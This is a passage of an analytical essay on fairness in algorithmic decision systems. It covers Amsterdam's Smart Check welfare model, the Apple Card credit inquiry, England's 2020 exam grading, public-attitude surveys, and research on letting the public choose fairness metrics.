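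Smart Check sent every application that scored above 0.56 for further investigation but did not reject anyone. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes, sometimes unannounced, and payments might be delayed in the meantime. By the city's own figures, more than half of its investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports, describes how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The city ran the journalists' tests on its own data because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records.

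| Quantity | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Metric that requires equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% | Demographic parity |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% | Equal false positive share |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% | Predictive parity |
| Wrongly flagged, among those not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% | Equal false positive rates |

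The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants on three of these metrics. It was biased against Dutch applicants on predictive parity, because a larger share of its flags were wrong for Dutch applicants than for non-Dutch ones.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted each group to bear the same amount of harm from needless investigations. It decided against equalising the false discovery rate (the third row) because it thought that measure focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the model's predictions and neglected the effect on vulnerable groups.

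That is a reasonable argument, but the false positive share has a weakness of its own. It counts wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in the group, including those who really were worth investigating. The base rates follow from the table. Wrongly flagged people made up 13.70% of Dutch applicants and 25.86% of the Dutch applicants who were not worth investigating, so the latter were 13.70/25.86 = 53% of the group. The same calculation gives 40% for non-Dutch applicants. The false positive share is the false positive rate multiplied by these figures:

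0.2586 × 0.53 = 0.137 for Dutch applicants

0.4388 × 0.40 = 0.177 for non-Dutch applicants

By the city's metric, non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but among people not worth investigating, they were 70% more likely to be flagged. Suppose the city had equalized its metric by lowering the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to 13.70%, with the same base rates. A non-Dutch applicant not worth investigating would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

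These percentages are a poor guide to how many people Smart Check would have affected in ordinary use. They imply that 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants in the data were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city also admitted that staff could interpret the label "investigation-worthy" subjectively. Any bias in past caseworkers' judgements would have affected both the model and the test of its fairness.

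### How the city corrected the bias

In May 2022 the city tested the first model on recent applications. Investigators rechecked the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The team knew the project could not continue unless they fixed this, so they turned to a technique called reweighting.

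Reweighting changes how much each past case counts when the model learns. In a simplified example, the training data contain 100 applicants with a Western nationality, 40 of them worth investigating, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them worth investigating. The designers count each Western applicant worth investigating as 1.25 people and each other Western applicant as 0.83. For non-Western applicants, they count those worth investigating as 0.83 each and the rest as 1.25 each. Half of each weighted group is now worth investigating, so the data no longer link nationality to being worth investigating. The model never saw nationality, but it could use facts that tend to go with it, and reweighting makes those facts less useful for prediction.

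Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions, and on the historical data, Western and non-Western applicants then had almost the same false positive share. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, as expected when base rates differ. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and this disparity also grew. The city had not checked whether applicants had children.

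A model that cannot meet every fairness test can still improve on several at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in concluding that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. Flagging fewer innocent non-Dutch applicants would have narrowed the gaps in the first, second and fourth rows of the table and widened only the gap in the third.

### What happened in the pilot

The sources give different dates for Smart Check's live pilot. The city planned to start in March 2023. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official Dutch entry for the model, dates the pilot from April to July, the city's research platform openresearch.amsterdam from April to August, and Lighthouse Reports from June to August. The dates may differ because the pilot started with a limited set of applicants and only later covered all new applications. In all three accounts, it was over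 by the end of that summer.

Sources also differ on when the project closed. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, announced in late November 2023 that he was stopping it. The city council agreed on 17 April, which must have been 2024 because councillors had first discussed an evaluation completed at the end of 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the closure to the fall of 2024, but this conflicts with both the city's account and Lighthouse's own description of its methods.

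The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. The bias had reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that investigations increased, while the chance of an investigation finding something barely changed. The account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. In the final evaluation it describes, the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

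The two accounts of performance are hard to reconcile. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model entirely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare model and caseworkers on the same applications. Any claim that the model did better or worse than caseworkers therefore depends partly on which earlier figures are chosen for comparison.

The accounts of bias are easier to reconcile, because 1,600 applications is a small sample for measuring bias. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women. Women would have been wrongly flagged 22% more often, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. The pilot therefore may not have shown that the model discriminated against women, though it did show that equality on historical data did not guarantee equality in use.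 Groot Wassink ended the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination.

### An objection that better numbers could not answer

City staff presented Smart Check to the Participation Council in the autumn of 2021. The council was an advisory body of up to 15 people, including welfare recipients and their advocates. In March 2022, two months before the first bias test and more than a year before the pilot, it advised the city to stop the project.

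It gave three reasons. It thought it was discriminatory to treat an applicant's age, among other things, as a sign of fraud. It thought processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

The city addressed the first reason by removing age and other variables, but a fairness metric could not address the other two. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and a model finds 24 of those and wrongly flags 10% of the other 970, at the same rates in every group. The model satisfies equalized odds, but the city would investigate 97 honest people to catch 24 dishonest ones. Someone who sees a request for bank statements as a small nuisance may think this is worthwhile, while someone who has had an investigator at the door may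 not. Smart Check's actual ratio might have been better, because it was meant to detect errors as well as fraud.

The city's best reply was that it already investigated many people needlessly, and that a good model would lower that number. The city projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection, since people who receive money in error may have to pay it back. If those projections had come true, rejecting the model would have left some welfare recipients worse off too.

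Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. In Amsterdam, the city's own analysis found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, and ending the pilot meant going back to those caseworkers. This made Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, uneasy about the decision. The objection to this double standard is stronger against politicians who stopped the model over bias and kept the caseworkers than against Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, who said the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory too.

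Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the full council would ever have supported Smart Check, and thought there was too much emotion in the group. He was probably right that no test result would have persuaded everyone, but emotion need not be the explanation. A person who thinks the city should not profile welfare applicants has no reason to change their mind when the error rates improve. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, accepted that Amsterdam had followed every recommendation for responsible AI, and still thought the project was "fundamentally a bad idea".

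The pilot's results gave some support to the council's objection about discrimination, which van der Vliet called "precisely one of the reasons" for its opposition. They had no bearing on its objections about privacy and democratic control, which would have remained even if the pilot had succeeded. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the elected city council, learned of it only in the month planned for the launch, and felt that the city was informing councillors instead of asking them.

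Amsterdam continued Smart Check for 20 months after the Participation Council told it to stop, and then ended it because of a problem that a metric could detect. The case gives little reason to think the council's objection alone would have ended the project. The council's 15 members also cannot represent the whole city, and nobody seems to have asked residents in general whether they thought Smart Check was justified.

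### Apple Card: the same standard for spouses with different records

Hardly anyone in the Apple Card dispute questioned a bank's right to assess credit applicants. Apple launched the card in August 2019 with Goldman Sachs, which made the lending decisions. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's co-founders reported a similar experience.

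The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) analysed nearly 400,000 applications from New York using regression, which estimates how much one characteristic matters when others are held constant. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The department found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, whether intentional or through disparate impact.

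Unlike all the group metrics, this test compares only women and men with similar finances. Suppose that 60% of men and 40% of women have long credit histories, and that a bank gives everyone with a long history a limit of $10,000 and everyone else $2,000. The average limit is $6,800 for men and $5,200 for women, but the regression finds no effect of sex. Passing the test shows that the bank applied one standard, but not whether credit history is a fair thing to judge people by.

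Most of the complainants had good access to credit elsewhere and were surprised to be refused or given a low limit. Many thought that spouses who shared their finances should receive the same terms. The department called this a common misconception, because lenders assess each person's own record, and the spouses who complained typically had different credit scores. For example, only one spouse might be named on the mortgage.

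The belief was mistaken about how lending works, but it is harder to dismiss as an opinion about how lending ought to work. A woman who has paid half of a mortgage for ten years has shown that she repays her debts, even if only her husband's name is on the loan. The bank's model could treat her exactly like a man with the same file and still not account for those payments.

Applicants also complained that nobody could explain their limits and that they had to wait six months to appeal. After the publicity, the bank dropped the waiting period and raised both wives' limits to match their husbands'. When the department asked, the bank could explain its decision for everyone who had complained to the department of discrimination. Federal law required lenders to explain refusals but not limits, so the bank had broken no rule by not explaining the limits to customers. The department still thought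 a quicker review would have given customers "a greater sense of fair treatment".

The department did not treat the result as proof that credit is fair. It pointed out that ordinary financial records can carry past discrimination into the present. Payday lenders, for instance, typically don't report repaid loans, but unpaid ones often appear in credit files. So people who rely on such loans because they have no bank nearby can damage their credit record but hardly improve it. A regression that holds credit history constant cannot detect this problem.

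### England's 2020 exam grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled the summer's exams because of the pandemic. Students in England still needed grades for their GCSEs, usually taken at 16, and for their A levels, which decide university places. Schools sent the exam boards a grade and a rank for each student in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, expected the teachers' grades to be far more generous than normal results, so it designed a model to adjust them.

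*Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level* (Lee, Stringer and Zanini, 2020) describes how the grading model worked. The model started from the distribution of grades that a school's students had achieved in the subject in previous years. It adjusted that distribution if that year's students had better or worse earlier results than their predecessors. It then assigned the grades to students in the order their teachers had ranked them.

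In a hypothetical case, a school has 20 students in a subject, and in past years 10% of its students got an A. This year's students have similar earlier results, so the model awards two As. If the teachers proposed five, the students ranked third to fifth don't get the As their teachers proposed, however good their work was.

Ofqual tested fairness by checking whether the gaps between groups had grown. Lee and colleagues compared the 2020 grades with the exam results of 2018 and 2019 by gender, ethnicity, first language, special educational needs, eligibility for free school meals and socio-economic status. They found no evidence that the adjusted grades were systematically biased against any of these groups. Ofqual was evaluating its own work, and at A level about 40% of entries from colleges and independent schools lacked demographic and socio-economic data. Still, nothing suggests that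 a large new gap went unnoticed.

Students received their A-level grades on 13 August, and by 17 August Ofqual had abandoned the model. Each student would instead receive the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's adjusted grade. In the simpler comparisons between groups, the abandoned grades were slightly closer to the pattern of earlier years than their replacements were, so those comparisons gave no reason to change.

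Students, parents, teachers and members of Parliament objected, mainly because the model graded students by their school's past results. A brilliant student could lose a grade because earlier students at the same school had done poorly. The model also relied more on teachers' grades for very small classes, which are more common in private schools.

MPs also raised the question of class. At grades C and above, the adjustment had lowered results by 10.42% for students from lower socio-economic groups and by 8.34% for those from higher ones, according to figures put to Ofqual in the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020). Ofqual replied that the final grade was what counted, and that gaps in final grades had hardly changed. Both claims could be true, because the MPs were comparing the adjusted grades with the teachers' grades,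 while Ofqual was comparing them with earlier exam results. Earlier research had found that teachers tend to overestimate disadvantaged students more, so adjusting grades to match the pattern of earlier results would lower those students' grades more.

Roger Taylor, who chaired Ofqual, told the committee that the fundamental mistake was believing that the system "would ever be acceptable to the public". He asked MPs to imagine 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would miss it on the day of the exam. The model had to assign those lower grades before anyone had sat a paper, to students who could all reasonably think of themselves as A students. The forecast might be accurate for the population, but individual students lost the chance to prove it wrong by sitting the exam.

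Taylor went further in a letter reported in Civil Service World's *A-Level row*, writing that the approach failed to win public confidence even where it worked as intended. According to Research Live's *Using statistical models for exam results 'impossible task', says Ofqual chair*, he also argued that a better algorithm would not have made the results significantly more acceptable. He had an interest in saying so, because it moved the blame from Ofqual's model to the government's decision to cancel exams, which Ofqual had advised against.

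There are two reasons to doubt that the public was rejecting the whole idea of grading by statistical forecast. First, a different metric might have caught part of the problem. Ofqual compared students by gender, ethnicity and social background, but the strongest complaint came from high achievers at schools with weak results, a group it did not compare. Ofqual knew about these students and was considering how to help them appeal. Second, the reversal could only raise grades. Its popularity may show that people preferred teachers' judgement to a statistical forecast, or simply that they preferred higher grades.

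### Which uses people reject

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a July and August 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults on whether AI should have a role in decisions about hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for medical procedures. For each type of decision, between 45% and 54% said that AI should not be used at all, and fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision without human supervision. A larger share would let AI assist, 34% with hiring and 26% with parole.

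Unfamiliarity cannot easily explain these answers, because 72% of respondents had used at least one major AI tool. They accept using AI themselves but are much warier of others using it to judge them. The sample came from an online panel and was weighted to match the population, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. The questions also left respondents to imagine the system, so someone who opposes AI in lending might make an exception for a model with equal error rates and a right of appeal.

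British surveys show how much opinion depends on the use. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) questioned 3,513 UK residents in late 2024 about eight uses of AI, including these four:

| Use | Think it beneficial | Concerned about it | Had heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 91% | 39% | 90% |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare | 47% | 59% | 18% |
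| Driverless cars | 45% | 75% | 93% |
| Mental health chatbots | 36% | 63% | 25% |

Concern about AI in welfare decisions had risen from 44% two years earlier, though the institute warns that the two samples differed. Only 18% had heard of this use before the survey, so most respondents were giving a first reaction. People who live with such a system might come to think better or worse of it.

General questions about AI produce blunter answers than questions about specific uses. In a poll of more than 2,000 UK adults, 41% said that AI is dangerous and should not be used in the public sector (Horton, 2025, *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*). Yet nine in ten respondents to the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey saw some benefit in police facial recognition, which is a public-sector use. People can see a benefit in a use without thinking it justified, but some of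 those who reject AI in the public sector as a whole would probably accept particular uses.

How a survey asks about a use of AI can affect whether people seem to accept it. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, the perceived benefits of using AI to assess loan applicants outweighed the concerns. In the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, people chose between pairs of uses and were averse to using AI for loan assessment. Loan assessment may have fared worse in this survey because the alternatives included detecting cancer. The use itself generally influenced people's choices more than the risks or benefits attached to it.

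People in that survey were particularly positive about using AI to identify those who need financial support. De Zwart had asked why Amsterdam did not build a model to find residents who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such a model would process much the same personal data as Smart Check and could make the same kinds of mistake, but a mistaken flag would lead to an offer of help instead of an investigation.

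National averages also hide disagreement. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) found that political orientation shapes how people in Britain see the uses of AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that people on lower incomes, who are more likely to need welfare, saw less benefit in AI relative to their concerns than richer people did, even after it allowed for other differences between them. Police facial recognition concerned 39% of the public but 57% of Black respondents and 52% of Asian respondents, who also worried more about false accusations. Many people reported both benefits and concerns about the same use, so these figures do not show that most Black or Asian respondents want the police to stop using it.

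## Whether public judgement should set the standard of fairness

People who reject a technically fair model might accept one that passed a test they chose. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the most appropriate notion of fairness is the one that "reflects people's idea of fairness in the given context". They call their work descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe is right and wrong, as opposed to normative ethics, the study of what is right. But their claim about the most appropriate notion is normative, so survey results alone cannot support it.

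### The argument for the metric people endorse

The argument for letting public judgement set the standard of fairness has two premises, that the standard should express the values of the people who live under it and that studies can reveal those values. If both are true, developers should use the metric that best matches the studies' findings.

The first premise is attractive because nobody else has an obviously better claim to decide. Srivastava and colleagues point out that no simple, widely accepted moral principle settles the question, and specialists disagree among themselves. A standard that ignores people's values may also achieve nothing. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes software for scheduling school start times in Boston. Its developers wanted to reduce racial disparities but overlooked other things that mattered to residents. Residents objected, and the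 city never adopted it.

But the premise can mean that people should have a say in the rules that govern them, which is a claim about legitimacy. It can also mean that a rule is fair because people endorse it, which is much harder to believe. Voters have a right to choose a tax rate, but someone who lost the vote can consistently accept that right and call the rate unjust. If fairness were whatever most people endorsed, anyone who opposed a popular form of discrimination would be wrong by definition. Even legitimacy may need more than approval. Lee and colleagues call a policy legitimate when the people under it have good reason to support it.

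Earlier experiments give three reasons to doubt the second premise. Online workers who judge invented defendants are not subject to the model's decisions, many participants misunderstand the metrics, and the results depend on how the information is displayed.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that people's values point to a single metric. Even the listed metric that best matches those values can be a poor match if people mainly care about something the list leaves out, such as a right of appeal.

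Saxena and colleagues defend the more modest view that public attitudes usefully inform discussion between technologists and ethicists. This view does not require the public to be right or to agree.

### Prejudice, framing and habit

*Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that Srivastava and colleagues make an assumption about human nature. If people can be quite unfair, it is unclear why their perceptions should be the basis for a fairness standard.

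The best reply is that the standard should rest on informed and considered judgements rather than first reactions. Philosophers also rely on judgements about cases. Hedden's argument about coins, for example, works only if readers agree that his predictor is fair. But philosophers compare such judgements and revise those that do not fit, until they reach reflective equilibrium. Ordinary people can do this too. One volunteer in the *WeBuildAI* study at first favoured large organisations in some cases and small ones in others. When asked to write down a rule, the volunteer decided that size should not matter, then checked this rule against new cases.

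Considered judgement is better evidence about fairness than a quick rating, but it is not conclusive, because a community can reason carefully from a shared false belief.

Prejudice is more dangerous when a majority holds it. Suppose a town has 800 residents from group A and 200 from group B, and all 1,000 answer a survey on which of two lending rules is fairer. If 70% of group A prefer a rule that harms group B, that rule wins with 560 of the 1,000 responses even if everyone in group B opposes it.

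Legal protection for minorities is the usual answer, because it removes some options before anyone votes. *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2024), a study of how people negotiate over metrics, cites the UK's Equality Act 2010 and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights as protecting people on grounds of age and gender. Lee and colleagues would similarly let people control an algorithm only within the bounds of public reason, so that principles everyone accepts can justify what it does. In their own study, which was about donated food, they also hid the addresses and types of the organisations that might receive it, in case participants guessed the race, age or gender of the people there and answered with prejudice.

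This reply protects minorities but weakens the original argument, since lawmakers and judges now set part of the standard. The protection is also incomplete because laws cover only certain characteristics and governments can weaken those laws, as US federal agencies did in 2026 when they abandoned disparate impact in lending.

How researchers ask a question also affects the values they find. In the food study, a staff member gave most weight to travel time when she chose between pairs of organisations, because the pairs reminded her of daily operations. When she wrote a general scoring rule, she prioritised poverty and income instead. Both answers were sincere, and a researcher using only one method would have missed the other answer.

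Researchers can reply to this objection by showing people both results and letting them choose. Lee and colleagues did so with 15 participants, who compared a rule they had written with a model that a computer had learned from their choices between pairs. Ten chose the learned model, including the member of staff, who decided that travel time mattered most in practice. But many had built that model last, so they may have chosen it because it was closest to their current thinking. One participant preferred his written rule, although it predicted 76% of his answers to new questions and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought that policy should come from principles and did not trust his reactions to individual cases. People can therefore disagree about which of their own judgements should count, and any method of asking them favours some of those judgements over others.

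Finally, people may grow used to bad treatment. Philosophers use the term adaptive preferences for wants that people have lowered to match what they can get. An applicant whose family has never had a loan may expect a refusal and see nothing unfair in it. Lindermayr and colleagues suggest that accepting a system may reinforce people's belief that it is fair, though they have not tested this. Tong and colleagues found something similar on a small scale in their cancer study, where participants preferred a final system that preserved an existing gap in accuracy between races.

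Researchers can reduce this problem by telling people what the alternatives are, or by asking others who have been treated better. But they should be slow to assume that a contented person has merely adapted, because experts could use that assumption to dismiss any answer they disliked.

### An explanation that made a discriminatory model look better

Informed judgement is a good reply to several of these objections, but somebody has to supply the information. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, July 2026) tested whether true statements could mislead people about a model. The term "trust junk", borrowed from earlier work, means material that raises trust in a model without helping anyone to assess it.

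One model predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, the test for becoming a lawyer in the United States. It used real records of about 20,000 candidates from the 1990s, and predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Because most candidates pass, the model was right 93.7% of the time, slightly less than the 94.8% it would have achieved by predicting that everyone would pass.

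The researchers randomly assigned 83 people to three versions of an explanation. In the shortest, participants learned that the model came from a prestigious university and saw the candidate's profile and the prediction. The second added accuracy statistics. The third also included charts of the candidate's grades and other characteristics, along with the profiles of three similar candidates. Everything in the third version was true, but it showed the similar candidates' actual exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

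Each person then predicted which of eight candidates would pass. People given the longest explanation agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two conditions. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3%. Their average score on a trust scale was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for people given the shortest explanation.

The effect on perceived fairness was weaker. On a seven-point scale, people given the shortest explanation rated the model's fairness towards different races at 3.9 on average, and the other two groups rated it at 4.8. The researchers found no significant difference in ratings of gender bias, general bias or ethics. The race result (p = 0.035) could easily be due to chance, because it was the only significant result among four questions. The written comments were consistent with the race ratings, however. Of the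 28 people given the shortest explanation, 12 mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other groups. Nobody in any group worked out the rule.

An earlier study, *How do I fool you?* (2019), gave people with relevant expertise different explanations of the same model. Only 10% trusted the model enough to deploy it when the explanation mentioned race and gender, but people were very likely to trust it when a misleading explanation left them out.

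A company could use such an explanation to win a public vote for a biased model, but it would struggle to get the bar exam model past an audit. The model fails every Black man and passes everyone else, so a demographic parity test would immediately show the bias.

This suggests that public judgement could be used to check a system rather than to define fairness. Complaints are often more useful for this than approval. If an applicant says that the bank's records are wrong, the bank has something to investigate, however many other customers are satisfied. A high average rating is less informative, because people may be badly informed or resigned. Prejudice and adaptation matter less when nobody treats a favourable rating as proof of fairness. However, checking a system in this way does not tell the bank which fairness metric to adopt.

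### Learning preferences from fairness ratings

Researchers have tried several ways of involving the public in that choice. In *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement*, Telukunta, Rao and colleagues (2024) tried to infer which metrics people care about without asking them to choose any.

They studied a model that predicts whether a kidney from a deceased donor will be accepted for a particular patient in the United States. They recruited 85 people online and analysed the answers of 75. Each participant saw ten donors, each matched with ten possible recipients. For each recipient, they saw some personal details, the model's prediction and the surgeon's actual decision. Participants then rated the model's fairness from 1 to 7, first overall and then between older and younger patients, women and men, and Black patients and others.

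The researchers assumed that each person's impression of unfairness is a weighted average of six metrics:

u = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w₆g₆

Each g is the gap between two groups on one metric, and each w is the weight the person gives that metric. The weights add up to 1. If u is near zero, the person should rate the model as fair. A program then searched for a single set of weights, shared by all the raters, that most closely predicted their actual ratings.

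| Metric | Weight for age | Weight for gender | Weight for race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Equal false positive rates | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Demographic parity | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Predictive parity | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Equal misclassification rates | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |

Telukunta and colleagues conclude that the public cares most about equal accuracy and hardly at all about equal opportunity. Their finding that participants saw the model as reasonably fair undermines this conclusion. The model did well on equal accuracy but badly on equal opportunity, where the gaps for age and gender were about 0.5. Suppose a participant gives the model the top rating because she trusts surgeons. The program can fit her rating only by giving most of the weight to metrics with small gaps, so it counts her as a supporter of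 equal accuracy.

It is also hard to distinguish between metrics in the ratings when the model does equally well on them. The model showed no bias on predictive parity either, yet that metric got almost no weight for age or gender. When the gaps on two metrics are both zero, shifting weight between them does not change the predicted rating. The researchers also report that the program did not converge properly when it started from equal weights, although it did from random ones.

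Small numbers are another problem, as they were in the experiment by Srivastava and colleagues. Usually only one or two of the ten people shown on a screen had received a kidney, so even participants who cared about equal opportunity could hardly have judged it from that screen.

### Recording disagreement with a model

Telukunta and Nadendla (2023), in *Towards Inclusive Fairness Evaluation via Eliciting Disagreement Feedback from Non-Expert Stakeholders*, proposed asking non-experts only whether they agree with a decision. A patient may be able to answer this even if they cannot say which kidney a surgeon should accept. The method combines the yes-or-no answers into a disagreement rate for each group and each possible output of the model.

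If the critic's opinion replaces the true outcome, some metrics can be calculated exactly from these rates. Equal accuracy then means that the critic agrees with the model equally often for each group. Predictive parity means that this holds among people who receive a given output.

Equal opportunity is harder to assess because it depends on which rating the critic would have given instead. Suppose a model rates 100 defendants as low, medium or high risk. It rates 40 of them high, and the critic agrees about 30. The share of defendants the critic considers high-risk whom the model also rated high then depends on the other 60. If the critic considers none of those 60 high-risk, the share is 30/30, or 100%. If the critic considers all of them high-risk, it is 30/90, or 33%.

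Telukunta and Nadendla use this wide range, but their data would allow a narrower one. A critic who agrees that a defendant is low-risk cannot also think the defendant is high-risk. If the critic disagrees with the model about only 15 of the other 60 defendants, the critic can consider at most those 15 high-risk, so the share is at least 30/45, or 67%.

The researchers tested the method on predictions from an earlier study, in which 400 online workers had each said whether 50 defendants would reoffend. Nobody had asked the workers about COMPAS's predictions, so the researchers counted a disagreement wherever a worker's answer differed from the tool's. Because there were only two possible answers, the researchers could tell from a disagreement what the worker thought, so they could compare their estimates with the correct values. The average error was about 12 percentage points for equal opportunity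 and 17 for equal false positive rates. These errors are too large for the estimates to be much use, since the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica reported was 22 points.

Even with better estimates, a prejudiced critic can make a biased model look fair if the critic's opinion replaces the true outcome. For example, if a critic thinks that nobody in group B deserves a loan, a bank that refuses them all will agree with the critic about every applicant in that group.

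### Voting on each decision

The *WeBuildAI* study went further and let people build an algorithm for an organisation they knew, 412 Food Rescue. Volunteers for this Pittsburgh charity drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that serve people in need. Staff decided where each donation went, often by convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. Sending food to the neediest areas could mean longer drives, so the charity had to choose between equity and efficiency.

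Over a year, Lee and colleagues worked with three staff members and with volunteers, donors and people from recipient organisations. Participants answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should receive a donation, based on eight factors such as travel time, the poverty rate and the date of the last donation. A program learned from these answers how much weight each person gave to each factor. Some participants also wrote their own scoring rules. This process produced 23 personal models, each of which could rank every eligible organisation on its owner's behalf.

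Whenever a donation arrives, the Borda rule combines the models' rankings of the eligible organisations. If ten organisations are eligible, a model's first choice gets nine points, its second eight and its last none. The organisation with the most points ranks first. All but one participant thought the weight of a vote should depend on the person's role. On average, they suggested giving 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Only three members of staff shared the 46%, so each counted for about eight times as much as a donor.

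The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with those of the staff.

| | Staff | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations for the half that received least | 5% | 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The Gini index is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one gets them all. Choosing organisations at random gave an index of 32. The algorithm spread donations more evenly and sent more food to poorer areas, without longer drives. But this was a simulation, and in practice a member of staff would choose from the algorithm's top twelve suggestions and might fall back into old habits.

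In interviews, participants said that involving different groups made the algorithm fairer and increased their trust. The study had no comparison group, and participants had spent hours building the algorithm with the researchers who interviewed them, so politeness or pride may have influenced their answers. One volunteer called the algorithm fair because everyone had helped to create it, but trusted the charity less after seeing that staff gave little weight to poverty and income.

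The people who eat the food had no vote. The researchers explain that the charity had no contact details for these people, who generally knew nothing about how it distributed donations, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. This was practical, but it leaves out the group with the most at stake, and an argument about "the people who live under" a standard would start with that group.

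Participants can also settle a rule in advance and then apply it. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a scheme for dividing public money between projects, citizens help set the parameters of the allocation rule. Each citizen later gets a receipt showing how the rule spent their share of a virtual budget.

### Majorities that go round in a circle

Voting can fail even when every voter is informed and sincere. Suppose three equal groups of voters rank three fairness metrics, A, B and C.

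| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two to one. Groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C by the same margin. Yet C beats A, because groups 2 and 3 prefer it. This is known as Condorcet's paradox. Whichever metric the bank adopts, there is another that two thirds of the voters prefer.

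Whoever organises the vote can then decide the result by choosing which pair goes first. If A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B faces C first, B wins and then loses to A. If C faces A first, C wins and then loses to B.

The Borda rule does not solve the problem. Each metric gets two points from one group, one from another and none from the third, so all three tie at three points. Unequal votes would break the tie, but not necessarily in a way that people would accept. If the groups have 40%, 35% and 25% of the votes, B wins with 110 points to A's 105 and C's 85, even though groups with 65% of the votes prefer A to B.

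The example shows that "the metric the public prefers" may not exist, even if researchers measure every individual's preferences perfectly. It does not show how often this happens. It did not happen among the 18 people who ranked metrics for Luo and colleagues' *EARN Fairness*. One metric beat every other in a head-to-head count of their published rankings, assuming each person preferred their top three metrics to the rest. It beat its closest rival 11 to 6.

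### Negotiating until everyone agrees

That metric was conditional statistical parity, which requires equal approval rates among people who are alike in ways that ought to matter, such as job, savings and credit history. New York's regulator applied a similar test to the Apple Card. The rival metric was counterfactual fairness, which requires that changing only someone's gender, for example, should not change the result.

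None of the 18 participants had a background in AI. Each spent an hour with software that explained eight fairness metrics, with a model that rated people's credit as good or bad as the example. They then ranked their top three metrics, said how large a gap between groups they would tolerate and gave reasons. Seven people put conditional statistical parity first, six counterfactual fairness and five consistency, a measure of individual fairness (two people ranked the last two equally). Nobody put demographic parity first. On average, participants would accept a gap of about 9 percentage points.

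The researchers then formed three teams of six people with different preferences, though one person did not attend, and gave them an hour to agree on a metric without help.

The first team eliminated the less popular metrics by vote but then split three to three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. It decided to use the first as the main test and the second when somebody complained.

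The second team asked everyone to defend their choices, but nobody changed their mind. A vote also failed because the team would accept only a unanimous result. It eventually agreed on conditional statistical parity, backed by counterfactual fairness and consistency.

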